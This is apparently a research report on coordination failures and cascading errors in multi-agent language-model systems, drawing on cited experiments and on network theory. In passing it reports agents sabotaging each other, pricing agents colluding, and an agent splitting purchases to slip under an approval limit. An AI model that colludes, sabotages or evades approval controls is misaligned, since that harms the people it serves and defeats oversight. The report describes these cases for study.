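# Coordination Failures and Cascading Instability in Systems of Several AI Agents

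## What a system of several AI agents is, and how it can fail as a whole

In this report, a multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that divide a task, pass results to one another and share files, machines and budgets. Each agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do next. Companies use these systems to write software, do research and handle office processes. A system can fail even when each agent does its own job reasonably well.

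Suppose two coding agents work on the same web shop. The first is tidying the code and renames the function `get_total` to `order_total` everywhere it occurs. The second is adding invoices. It started from a copy of the code made before the renaming, so its new invoice page calls `get_total`. Each agent tests its own copy, and every test passes. The two changes touch different files, so the version-control software merges them without reporting a conflict. The merged program then crashes when a customer opens an invoice, because `get_total` no longer exists. Inspecting either agent's work alone could not have revealed the fault.

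Xia, Wu and Park (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, using 12 helper functions from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. A script renamed a helper, gave it a new required argument or changed the type of its result, while an agent that could not see the change wrote code that used the helper. In 105 of 108 runs, the merged code failed tests that each half passed alone. A short message describing the other change prevented the failure in 89 of 108 runs. These results show that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary practice. The researchers also had agents work on 417 pairs of real, already accepted changes to Django, and found one such failure in 834 runs. Reviewers had probably made those changes compatible before accepting them, so this low rate can't be used to estimate how often unreviewed parallel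 work fails this way.

### Agents, contexts and shared state

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads a text and chooses an action, ordinary software carries out the action and appends the result to the text, and the model reads the text again. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the surrounding software the harness. Most actions are tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format to open a file, run a program, query a database or send a message. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, reserves "agent" for a system that decides its own next step, and uses "workflow" for a script that calls a model at predetermined steps.

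A model's context is the text it can read when it decides what to do. It includes the instructions, the messages received so far, the files the agent has opened and the results of its tool calls. If the agent opened a file twenty minutes ago, the context shows the file as it was then. If another agent has edited the file since, the context doesn't show that unless the harness adds a notice.

Agents affect each other in two ways, through hand-offs and through shared state. In a hand-off, one agent's output becomes another agent's input. For example, a research agent sends a summary to a writing agent, which then has only that summary to work from. Shared state is anything that several agents can read and change, such as files, databases, queues and message boards. The two agents in the web shop interfered with each other through shared state, without exchanging any messages.

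Keeping agents' separate contexts consistent takes many tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Xue and colleagues studied how agent teams used tokens while building software for 104 tasks. Repeated exploration of the same material took 26.8% of the tokens, and rework after incompatible decisions took another 22.2%. A language model classified the token use, so these figures are estimates. By this count, close to half of the tokens were used because agents didn't know what the others knew or had decided.

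### Three common arrangements

In a pipeline, agents work one after another in a fixed order. One might extract figures from a document, the next check them and a third write the report. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) recommends pipelines for step-by-step and multi-stage processing, and lists them among the five patterns that reached a stable release in July 2026. A pipeline is easy to follow, but an early mistake passes through every later stage.

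The second arrangement has an orchestrator, an agent or program that splits up a task, gives the parts to workers and combines their results. Research assistants and coding tools often work like this. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a main agent can start "subagents" that each have their own context and report back to it. The workers seldom see the whole task, as Reid and colleagues point out, so they have trouble noticing if the orchestrator divides it badly.

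Peers with a shared board organise themselves by picking tasks from a common list, posting findings and writing to each other. Claude Code has an experimental version of this, which is off by default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends it for reviews and for testing rival explanations of a bug, and advises against it where several agents would edit the same file or where the steps depend heavily on one another. Peers also meet when different people each send an agent into the same space. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) cites group food orders and workplace chat channels as places where this already happens. In all four of its simulated environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody.

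Real systems mix these forms. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) set a team of 1,000 agents to proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The team had one lead and 999 helpers, but the helpers also claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database.

The choice between central and decentralised control is an old one in computing. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off. A central coordinator needs fewer messages and prevents conflicting edits, but if assignments are fixed, one slow worker can hold up the rest. Peers can redistribute the work, but they need more messages and have more conflicts. Current models seem to work better under central control. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they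 can treat one another like tools, with a clear request and a clear reply, but have trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals.

### Four ways the whole can fail

A coordination failure is a bad joint outcome caused by how the agents' actions combine, whether or not any single agent made a mistake. Four kinds matter most.

- Inconsistent shared state: agents act on, or leave behind, versions of the same information that disagree. In an example from Xia and colleagues, one agent makes a shop faster by keeping copies of prices in memory, another adds a bulk update that writes only to the database, and customers go on seeing 100 after the price has dropped to 80.
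- Waiting without end: each agent waits for something that only another waiting agent can provide. A coding agent has reserved the only test machine and needs a configuration file, while a testing agent has reserved the file and needs the machine.
- Resource exhaustion: the agents together use up a limited good that each of them needs. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system of limited capacity, they flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs.
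- Error cascade: one agent's mistake spreads because other agents accept it and build on it. Reid and colleagues imagine a forecasting agent that misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, after which a purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks.

One kind of failure can turn into another. For example, an agent that waits too long may restart the job from scratch, and if many agents do this, the budget runs out.

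### Cascading, independent and correlated failures

A failure cascades when it makes another failure more likely by helping to cause it. If A is the first failure and B the second, then P(B | A) is greater than P(B). In the factory example, this effect can grow as the error spreads, because the planning agent receives both the inflated forecast and a confirmation that materials for 105,000 units are coming. The confirmation looks like a second piece of evidence, although it rests on the same misread chart.

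Many failures can occur in a short time without a cascade. If a thousand agents each do one task per round and fail on one task in a hundred, about ten will fail each round by chance alone, and repairing one won't help the others.

Correlated failure is easier to confuse with a cascade, because in both cases one failure makes it more likely that you will find another. Correlated failures have a common cause, such as a shared model, prompt or situation. Reid and colleagues describe five fraud-detection agents, all derived from one model, that miss a new type of fraud because the model misreads a certain turn of phrase. Suppose each agent misses one fraud in ten. If their misses were independent, all five would miss the same fraud once in 100,000 cases. If they share the blind spot completely, all five miss one fraud in ten, and the system reports high confidence because the agents agree.

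Correcting one agent's error shows whether a failure is a cascade or a shared blind spot. If the forecast is corrected before the purchasing agent reads it, the later mistakes disappear, whereas correcting one of the five fraud detectors leaves the other four still missing the fraud. Checks at the hand-offs between agents therefore help against a cascade, while using different models or methods helps against a shared blind spot. The two failures can also combine when copies of one model all accept the same wrong input.

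### What language models add to ordinary distributed software

Engineers have long built systems from many computers that cooperate over a network. Mieczkowski and colleagues argue that agent teams share four properties with these systems: each part has access to only its own portion of the whole, the parts work at the same time, they communicate by messages, and any of them may fail. Much of the theory developed for networked computers therefore applies to agent teams, though it fits language models less well in four respects.

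The first is the length of time between reading and writing. A conventional program often reads a value and writes back a new one within milliseconds. An agent may read a file, reason, run tests and write its change five minutes later. Suppose others change that file at random moments, once every ten minutes on average. The chance of a change during a gap of t minutes is then 1 − e^(−t/10). This is about 1 in 60,000 for a gap of ten milliseconds, which a programmer might get away with ignoring, but 39% for a gap of five minutes.

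Agents also write to each other in ordinary language, which leaves room for misunderstanding that a fixed data format would rule out. Reid and colleagues give the example of a power-grid agent that reports a substation as "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. The agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand knocks the substation out again. More communication alone does not solve the problem. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents two compatible features to add to the same code and let them exchange messages freely. The pairs succeeded on average 30% less often than one agent that did both jobs. Messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but did not improve overall success, because agents ignored direct questions, sent information too late to be useful,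 or broke promises that their partners were relying on. The test used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

An agent's errors can also look like normal output. A crashed server usually stops responding or returns an error code, and other programs can react to either. But an agent that has misread a chart returns a fluent, correctly formatted forecast, which no timeout or format check will catch, and the receiving agent typically treats it as correct.

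Finally, copies of one model behave more alike than people in a group do. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once to build a game together, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents were free to build anything impressive and could talk to each other first, yet more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that computes realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself, and hit similar failures. Agents with different histories would presumably vary more. But agents in one company's system commonly share a model and often much of their instructions, so a bad decision by one suggests that the others could make it too.

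### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Failures between agents also differ by the agents' goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides them into three groups. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that leaves everyone worse off than necessary. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should not, for example when they are sellers who should compete.

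Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two driving models. They trained one to make way for ambulances by pulling to the right and the other by pulling to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Experiments by Anthropic produced examples of conflict and collusion. Three agents told to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, began to sabotage one another. In a simulated market, agents that set prices agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

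The main subject here is miscoordination, because usually one person or company deploys several agents on one job. Hammond and colleagues consider this the most likely way for agents to come to share a goal. Error cascades fit the scheme less well. The forecasting agent had the right goal but misread a chart. Hammond and colleagues treat such lapses of competence separately, among the factors that make all three kinds of failure more likely.

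Reid and colleagues start from the agents' weaknesses instead, and identify six failure modes for organisations that control all the agents. They use the misread chart to illustrate a cascading reliability failure, the "stable" substation to illustrate an inter-agent communication failure, and the five fraud detectors to illustrate monoculture collapse. In a fourth mode, conformity bias, agents tend to adopt a view that one of them has voiced, as when a panel of planning agents follows the first speaker in favouring social-media advertising and drops the channels that would have suited the product. Conformity bias looks like monoculture collapse from outside, but it arises from agents influencing each other, which monoculture collapse does not require.

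Their fifth mode is deficient theory of mind, in which agents fail to consider what other agents know or are about to do. For example, a stock agent and a pricing agent both learn that demand for old games consoles will soar. The stock agent orders huge quantities, assuming prices won't change, while the pricing agent raises the price by 250%, and the consoles sit unsold in the warehouse. The sixth and last mode, mixed-motive dynamics, is conflict inside a single organisation. For instance, an agent that must keep shelves full splits its purchases into orders of $9,999 to avoid the $10,000 approval limit set by an agent that must save cash. Other lists are more detailed. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Stoica and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 failure modes derived from records of real runs.

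Researchers disagree about whether better models will eliminate miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect the problem to shrink as models got better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Eighteen months later, Anthropic concluded that coordination does not follow naturally from greater intelligence. Its experiment with teams of up to 80 agents building a game partly supports both views. The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of changes to the common code but got few of them merged. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of theirs merged, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes merged.

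## What earlier research found about failures that spread

Researchers studied cascades long before language models existed. Their theories describe three ways one failure can cause another. When a part fails, its work can overload the parts that take it over, a part can fail because the parts it depends on have failed, and a person can copy someone else's mistake. In the 1990s, computer scientists who built groups of simpler software agents began to design ways to detect and repair failures between the agents.

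### Overload

Suppose ten machines each carry 80 units of work, and the remaining machines share a failed machine's work equally. If one fails, the other nine must carry about 88.9 units each. All nine survive if each can handle 90 units, but all nine fail if each can handle only 88. In general, n equally loaded machines survive the loss of one if each has spare capacity of at least 1/(n − 1) of its normal load. That is 100% for two machines, 11% for ten and about 1% for a hundred.

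Work in real networks rarely spreads so evenly. In 2002, Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled a network in which every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them. A node's load is the number of shortest paths that run through it. Its capacity is C = (1 + α)L, where L is its initial load and α is its spare capacity as a fraction of that load. When a node fails, traffic takes new paths, and any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails permanently. This repeats until no remaining node is overloaded.

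Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had a large share of the links. Losing a randomly chosen node usually did little damage. But with 20% spare capacity, losing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. When every node had exactly three links, no cascade occurred even with only 5% spare capacity. The most dangerous nodes aren't always those with the most links. In a model of the power grid of the western United States, removing the best-connected nodes caused no large cascade, but removing a single heavily loaded node shrank the connected part of the grid by more than half, even when every node could carry twice its normal load.

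The next node to fail may be far from the first. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) gives an example from the British power grid in which the failure of one line overloads distant lines. According to *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), researchers still cannot fully explain how overloads spread over such distances.

For this theory to apply to AI agents, the remaining parts must automatically take over a failed part's work, and too much work must make a part fail. A pool of workers that pick tasks from a common list meets the first condition. The second holds less often, because an overloaded service may only delay or refuse requests. However, agents that respond by sending more requests can create an overload that sustains itself. The theory also doesn't fit a lone orchestrator, because if it fails, no other part can take over its work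 and the work stops. Adding a second orchestrator that normally does half the work helps only if it can handle all of it.

### Dependence on neighbours

A part can also fail because too many of its neighbours have failed. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) assumed that this happens when the share of failed neighbours reaches a fixed threshold. He was mostly thinking of people who adopt a new product once enough of their acquaintances have, but he placed failures in power networks in the same broad class of problems.

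With a threshold of 0.18, one failed neighbour out of five (a share of 0.20) is enough to tip a part, but one out of six (0.167) isn't. A single failure can therefore tip only parts with five or fewer neighbours, which Watts calls vulnerable. Parts with six to eleven neighbours need two failures.

A single failure can spread widely only if enough vulnerable parts are connected to each other. Suppose the links are random and each part has z neighbours on average. A failure that reaches a part along one link continues along its other links if the part is vulnerable, and stops otherwise. With a threshold of 0.18, each link leads on average to z × P(X ≤ 3) further links, where X follows a Poisson distribution with mean z. By Watts's condition, the failure can keep spreading only if this number is above 1.

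| Average number of neighbours (z) | Further links per link |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

When the parts have one neighbour each, they are too poorly connected for a failure to spread far, and when they have eight, most have too many healthy neighbours for one failure to affect them.

Near the upper limit, large cascades are rare, but they are bigger than those near the lower limit. Most failures in a dense network die out quickly because one failure can't tip the parts around it. Occasionally a failure starts among connected vulnerable parts and brings them all down. Their better-connected neighbours then have several failed neighbours at once, so they fail too, and the failure spreads through the many links to almost the whole network. In a simulation with 1,000 parts and 6.14 neighbours on average, Watts saw one large cascade in 1,000 trials, and it reached essentially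 every part. (The formula puts the limit slightly lower, at about 5.8, but it is exact only for infinitely large networks.) The network would have looked very stable until that trial, so a long record of small, harmless failures is weak evidence that a densely connected system is safe.

In infection-style models, by contrast, each contact has its own chance of passing something on, so adding links makes wide spread easier (*Epidemic processes in complex networks*, 2014). The effect of adding links between agents therefore depends on whether an agent accepts a claim after hearing it once or only when enough of its sources agree.

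Hand-offs between agents usually run in one direction, so only an agent's incoming links should count toward its threshold. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* adapts the threshold rule in this way. With a threshold of 0.18, an orchestrator that reads twenty reports would go wrong after four bad ones. In a pipeline, each agent has only one input, so a single failure always reaches the threshold.

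The rule also assumes that an agent gives all its inputs equal weight, but a language model may let one confident report outweigh nineteen cautious ones. The calculation starts from a single failure, whereas agents that share a model may fail together. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that if enough parts fail at the start, large cascades occur whatever the threshold.

### Systems that need each other

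Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. A blackout in Italy in 2003 prompted research on such pairs of networks, according to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017). Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues worked out how a pair can collapse in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009). In their model, every node in network A depends on one node in network B, and vice versa. Some nodes in A fail at random, and their partners in B fail with them. Each network then breaks into pieces, and only nodes in its largest piece keep working. The nodes lost from A this way take down their partners in B, which breaks B into smaller pieces. This takes down more of A, and the cycle repeats until no more nodes fail.

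A single random network with four links per node keeps a large connected piece until 75% of its nodes have failed. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse once about 39% of the nodes in one of them have failed, because the fraction that must survive the initial damage is 2.4554/4, or 0.61. The collapse is also sudden, with about 31% of the nodes still working at the critical point and practically none after slightly more damage. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin, 2025) reports that each failure causes one more on average as the collapse begins. The number of new failures per step may therefore look steady at first, even when the system is about to collapse.

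Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs, or well-connected nodes, make two networks that depend on each other more fragile under random failures, even though they make a single network more resistant. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and it fails when that node is cut off.

Agent systems can contain similar loops. For example, coding agents may need a test server that operations agents maintain, while the operations agents need the coding agents to repair their scripts. The theory applies if neither group has a substitute for what the other provides, and if an agent cut off from the main group stops working. Either condition can fail, since the coding agents might run simple tests on their own machines, or a person might restart the server. The percentages come from very large random networks, so they don't apply to a planned team of ten. But the mechanism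 still works in a small team, and giving one side a fallback breaks the loop.

### Copying earlier decisions

People often see what others chose without knowing why. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that rational people in this position can repeat a mistake indefinitely. In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private hint and sees all earlier decisions, but not the hints behind them.

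Suppose each hint is right 75% of the time. The first person follows their hint. The second can work out what that hint was, and flips a coin if their own hint contradicts it. If both adopt, the third person should adopt even if their own hint is bad. Their bad hint cancels out the first person's good one, and the second person's decision still makes "good" slightly more likely than "bad", at 58%. Since the third person would adopt either way, the fourth person learns nothing from their decision. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them, a pattern called an informational cascade.

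If each person's hint is right with probability p, the chance of a wrong cascade is (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. For p = 0.75 this is 19%. A person deciding alone is wrong 25% of the time, so a queue of a thousand people does only slightly better than one person. If eleven people voted without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong only about 3% of the time.

These cascades break easily because they rest on the hints of only a few early people. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, with 1,000 people and hints that are right 75% of the time, making an average of one hint public raises the chance of a correct cascade from 81% to 86%, and making ten public raises it to 98%. If the best-informed person decides first, everyone copies them and the others' information is lost, but a better-informed person who decides later can break a wrong cascade.

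The same thing could happen when several AI agents review a change to a program in turn, each seeing the earlier verdicts. Having each agent write its verdict before seeing any others would prevent this. But the theory assumes that each reviewer has separate evidence. Copies of one model that read the same file have much the same evidence, so a secret vote among eleven of them would gain far less than the 3% figure suggests. The theory also assumes that reviewers see verdicts without reasons, but agents can pass on their reasons and test results for later reviewers to check.

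Finally, the people in the theory copy others only because it is the best use of their information. A language model may instead go along with an earlier answer because it tends to conform, a bias that Reid and colleagues describe. In that case, a little new evidence might not be enough to change its answer.

### Sentinel agents

Before language models, an agent was typically a conventional program that followed fixed rules for what messages to send to other programs and when. In 1996, Hägg proposed adding "sentinels", separate agents that watch over the others. A sentinel could switch to a different way of solving a problem, exclude a faulty agent or alert a human operator. Engineers had to adapt the sentinels to every new application, a drawback that Klein and Dellarocas explain in *Domain-Independent Exception Handling Services That Increase Robustness in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2000).

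Klein and Dellarocas wanted sentinels that engineers could reuse. They argued that a group's typical failures depend on its protocol and hardly at all on its subject matter. Their main example was the Contract Net, a protocol in which an agent announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the winner does the work, perhaps subcontracting parts of it. They listed what each agent relies on the others to do, then asked how each commitment could be broken. For instance, a message can be garbled, go to the wrong place or arrive at the wrong time.

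Researchers collected more than 300 types of failure, along with remedies. Some occur even when no agent makes an error. In "resource poaching", for example, long, unimportant tasks occupy all the workers, so urgent tasks must wait. A sentinel, or monitoring program, can detect this by comparing the average priority of the waiting tasks with that of the tasks in progress. The same check would work on a task list for language-model agents, as long as the priorities are accurate.

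*An Experimental Evaluation of Domain-Independent Fault Handling Services in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Dellarocas and Klein, 2000) tested sentinels in a simulation where agents sometimes died in the middle of a task. Each job could involve up to 15 agents in four levels, with each agent above the bottom level hiring two others. In one version, agents waited until a deadline passed and then announced the task again. If an agent at the bottom died, the agent that had hired it could miss its own deadline, which made the agent above that one start again too, and so on to the top. In the other version, sentinels regularly checked whether each agent was alive. When one died, they immediately notified the agent that had hired it and looked for another agent that could use the partial work already under way.

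Agent deaths made long tasks in the deepest chains take six to seven times as long without sentinels and about 1.6 to 2.2 times as long with them. But sentinels made things slightly worse when tasks were short and workers scarce. Because they noticed deaths sooner, more agents announced their tasks again and competed for the few free workers, which added to the overload.

The same chain of restarts can occur when an orchestrator's subagents start subagents of their own, so it makes sense to report a crash up the chain immediately rather than let each level time out. The sentinels required agents only to answer "are you alive?" and to obey an instruction to cancel a task and announce it again. But the experiment covered only agents that died, which are easier to recognise than a language-model agent that has misunderstood its task and still answers that it is alive.

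Klein and Dellarocas considered agents that return bad work, and suggested keeping a record of each agent's past performance. That works only if someone can tell when the work is bad. They left open how a sentinel should choose between several possible causes of a symptom such as a late result.

Fixed protocols also make promises easy to track. Under the Contract Net, every award is a message of a known type, so a sentinel can track who has promised what to whom. Language-model agents often make promises in ordinary conversation, and a sentinel can reliably check these only if the agents also record them in a fixed form, such as a task list entry with an owner and a deadline.

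### Diagnosing disagreements

In some coordination failures every agent keeps working, but they disagree about what the team is doing. *Handling coordination failures in large-scale multi-agent systems* (2006) treats detecting such disagreements as particularly important for teamwork. Klein and Dellarocas summarise an early method by Kaminka and Tambe in which agents watched whether their teammates followed the team's rules. When a teammate didn't, the agents used a model of teamwork to find the cause.

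Later researchers tried to reduce the number of agents that had to be watched, and moved from fault-based to model-based detection. A fault-based detector checks for a list of known failures, so it misses any that nobody thought to include. A model-based detector has a description of correct coordination and reports any departure from it. Kalech and Kaminka extended this approach to diagnosis, using rules about which agents must act together and which must not act at the same time.

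If a planner, a coder and a tester should all be working on version 2 of a design, but the tester is still using version 1, a model-based detector can report the disagreement even if nobody has listed "tester uses old design" as a possible fault. This kind of diagnosis shows where agents disagree, but finding out who is right takes further evidence. The simplest explanation is that the tester is wrong, since correcting one agent restores agreement. But if someone withdrew version 2 and only the tester heard about it, the other two are wrong.

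It also requires knowing what each agent is doing or assuming. In a conventional agent, a program can often read this from a variable. A language-model agent's assumptions are spread through its context, and its own account of them may be wrong. If each agent had to record the design version with every result, an ordinary program could compare the records. An agent could still write "version 2" while following details of version 1 that remain in its context, so it is safer for the harness to record which version the agent opened.

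## Deciding whether a task needs several agents and how to divide it

Most coordination failures, such as agents disagreeing about which version of a design is current, disappear if one agent does the whole job, so a team is worth building only if it has a clear advantage. A team may finish sooner, read more material than fits into one agent's context, or include an agent that checks the work without sharing the assumptions behind it. The dependencies between parts of the job largely determine whether the team succeeds.

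### How much time a team can save

Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, and nine of those hours are work that several agents could do at the same time. Five agents finish that work in 1.8 hours, but the remaining hour takes as long as before. The team needs 2.8 hours, so it is 3.57 times as fast as one agent. Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967, gives the general rule:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

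Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel, and n is the number of agents.

| Share that can run in parallel | Speedup with five agents | Limit with any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.57 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.25 |

Amdahl's law leaves out the time that agents spend dividing the work, exchanging messages and repairing conflicts. If half of a ten-hour job can run in parallel, five agents need six hours before coordination, and a four-hour coordination delay cancels the gain. If only a fifth can run in parallel, they need 8.4 hours, and a delay of 1.6 hours cancels the gain.

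Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the law on teams of one to five agents. Each team wrote 20 short Python functions that together formed a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data or a library for drawing images. Each function had its own file, a precise description and ready-made tests. In the most parallel version of each job, 18 functions were independent of each other. The mixed version had a chain of ten functions, each needing the one before, and the most serial version had a chain of 16. All agents in a team ran on the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2).

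In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions in advance and gave each chain to a single agent. As the law predicts, parallel jobs gained most from extra agents and serial jobs gained almost nothing. Even on parallel jobs, teams typically reached a speedup of only 2.19, and all except those using Claude fell clearly short of the law's limit. On serial jobs, teams on average used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and worked 1.13 times as fast.

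In the second experiment, the agents chose their own tasks from a shared list.

| Median result | Tasks assigned in advance | Tasks chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speedup of 0.88 means the team took longer than one agent would have. Agents wrote to the same file at once, replaced files that teammates had already written, or started on functions before the ones they depended on existed. In one run, three agents claimed the first function, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places while another planned to round to three. Self-organising teams also sent more messages and had more idle rounds, in which agents communicated but finished nothing. One blocked agent announced in 13 consecutive rounds that it was "standing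 by".

Letting agents choose their own tasks reduced the delay from stragglers, or unusually slow agents, by only about a second per round, far too little to make up for the conflicts. The comparison probably makes the self-organising teams look better than they were, because only they ran out of time, and the researchers repeated those runs and left out the ones that never finished. However, the "central coordinator" in the first experiment was an ordinary program with a complete list of dependencies. A language model acting as orchestrator would have to work out the dependencies itself and might divide a job less well.

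### When teams produced better results

A slower or more expensive team may still be worthwhile if it succeeds more often. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In independent teams, agents worked without communicating, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. Central teams had an orchestrator that divided the work and checked the results. Decentralised teams debated until they agreed, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and messages between workers. All of them had the same prompts, tools and total budget.

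| Task | Success of one agent | Change with an independent team | Change with a central team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative to a single agent's success rate, so +80.8% in financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Decentralised teams did best in web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all tasks and all four kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

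The financial tasks divided well because separate agents could study the news, the company's filings and its operations. In Minecraft, a video game in which players combine materials into objects, each step depends on the last. One agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, laying out the stone and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and an inventory check to another, although every agent could already see the inventory and looking up the recipe took no time.

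A centralized team took 27.7 turns on average, while a single agent took 7.2. Because the total token budget was fixed, messages between agents left fewer tokens for thinking about the task. The fixed budget makes this a fair test of the arrangement, but a company that can pay for extra tokens may get more out of a team than it would under this budget.

Teams tended to do worse than one agent when that agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, since there was less room to improve. This threshold is only a rough guide, because Kim and colleagues calculated it from two estimates, one of which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Decentralised teams also did better than one agent on the office tasks, where one agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so one agent's success rate on the same tasks is probably higher now.

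The researchers also report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for central ones. These are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' traces. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for one agent, so the 17.2 doesn't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The lowest figure for central teams is plausible, because an orchestrator can reject a mistake before it enters the final answer. But in the researchers' statistical model, error amplification had no clear effect on success once they accounted for differences such as the number of turns.

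No single team size is best. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while central teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in web development, teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, so smaller teams were cheaper overall.

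### Dividing information

Some jobs involve more material than one context can hold. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can work out a correct answer when each has only part of the data. Teams of 2 to 100 agents, using three open-weight models, worked on 30 tasks such as finding the largest number, calculating running totals and sorting a list. Every agent had to submit the complete answer.

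Pairs of GPT-OSS-120B agents solved 82% of the simplest tasks, while one agent with all the data solved 96.7%. On tasks such as sorting, where any piece of data can affect any part of the answer, pairs solved 41% and the single agent solved 80%. Teams of 50 agents, working with correspondingly more data, solved none of these harder tasks, while one agent with all of that data solved 26.7%.

Liu and colleagues examined about 300 runs, half of them successful, for errors. In 37.2% of the runs, agents submitted an answer before they had enough information. In 29.9% they submitted different answers, and in 28.6% they had all the data but calculated wrongly. These problems often occurred together. One agent submitted 208 instead of 114 after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. Ordinary software could prevent such early submissions by blocking an answer until every part has arrived. Most real jobs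 need only one agent to report the result, which would remove the disagreements but not the wrong calculations.

Groups of agents using newer models lose information too. Anthropic gave each of four agents different facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. Groups using its Mythos 5 model chose the best option about 85% of the time, and groups using other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. It is therefore safer to divide a job so that each agent has all the information it needs for its own decisions.

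### Searching together and building together

Looking for security flaws suits a team because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic told 45 agents to search 15 open-source projects and gave them a forum to coordinate and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. The team, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Isolated agents, each assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

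The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of them were outside the core code, where the isolated agents had been told to look. Within the core code, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Much of the team's advantage therefore came from its freedom to choose where to look, and the experiment didn't test whether isolated agents with the same freedom would have done as well. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, which is a good reason to use both.

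Agents that build one program together depend on each other much more. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 team proposed 876 changes to the shared code, and the Opus 4.6 team proposed 980. The share of proposed changes that made it into the code fell steeply as teams grew. Changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Of the newer models, only Sonnet 5 overcame this problem without keeping its agents to separate files.

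Giving the agents fixed roles or making one of them chief executive made little difference. The games were all poor, so a high share of accepted changes doesn't show that a team is building something good. Agents that work in separate files can also produce parts that don't fit together, as the web shop example showed.

### The dispute between Cognition and Anthropic

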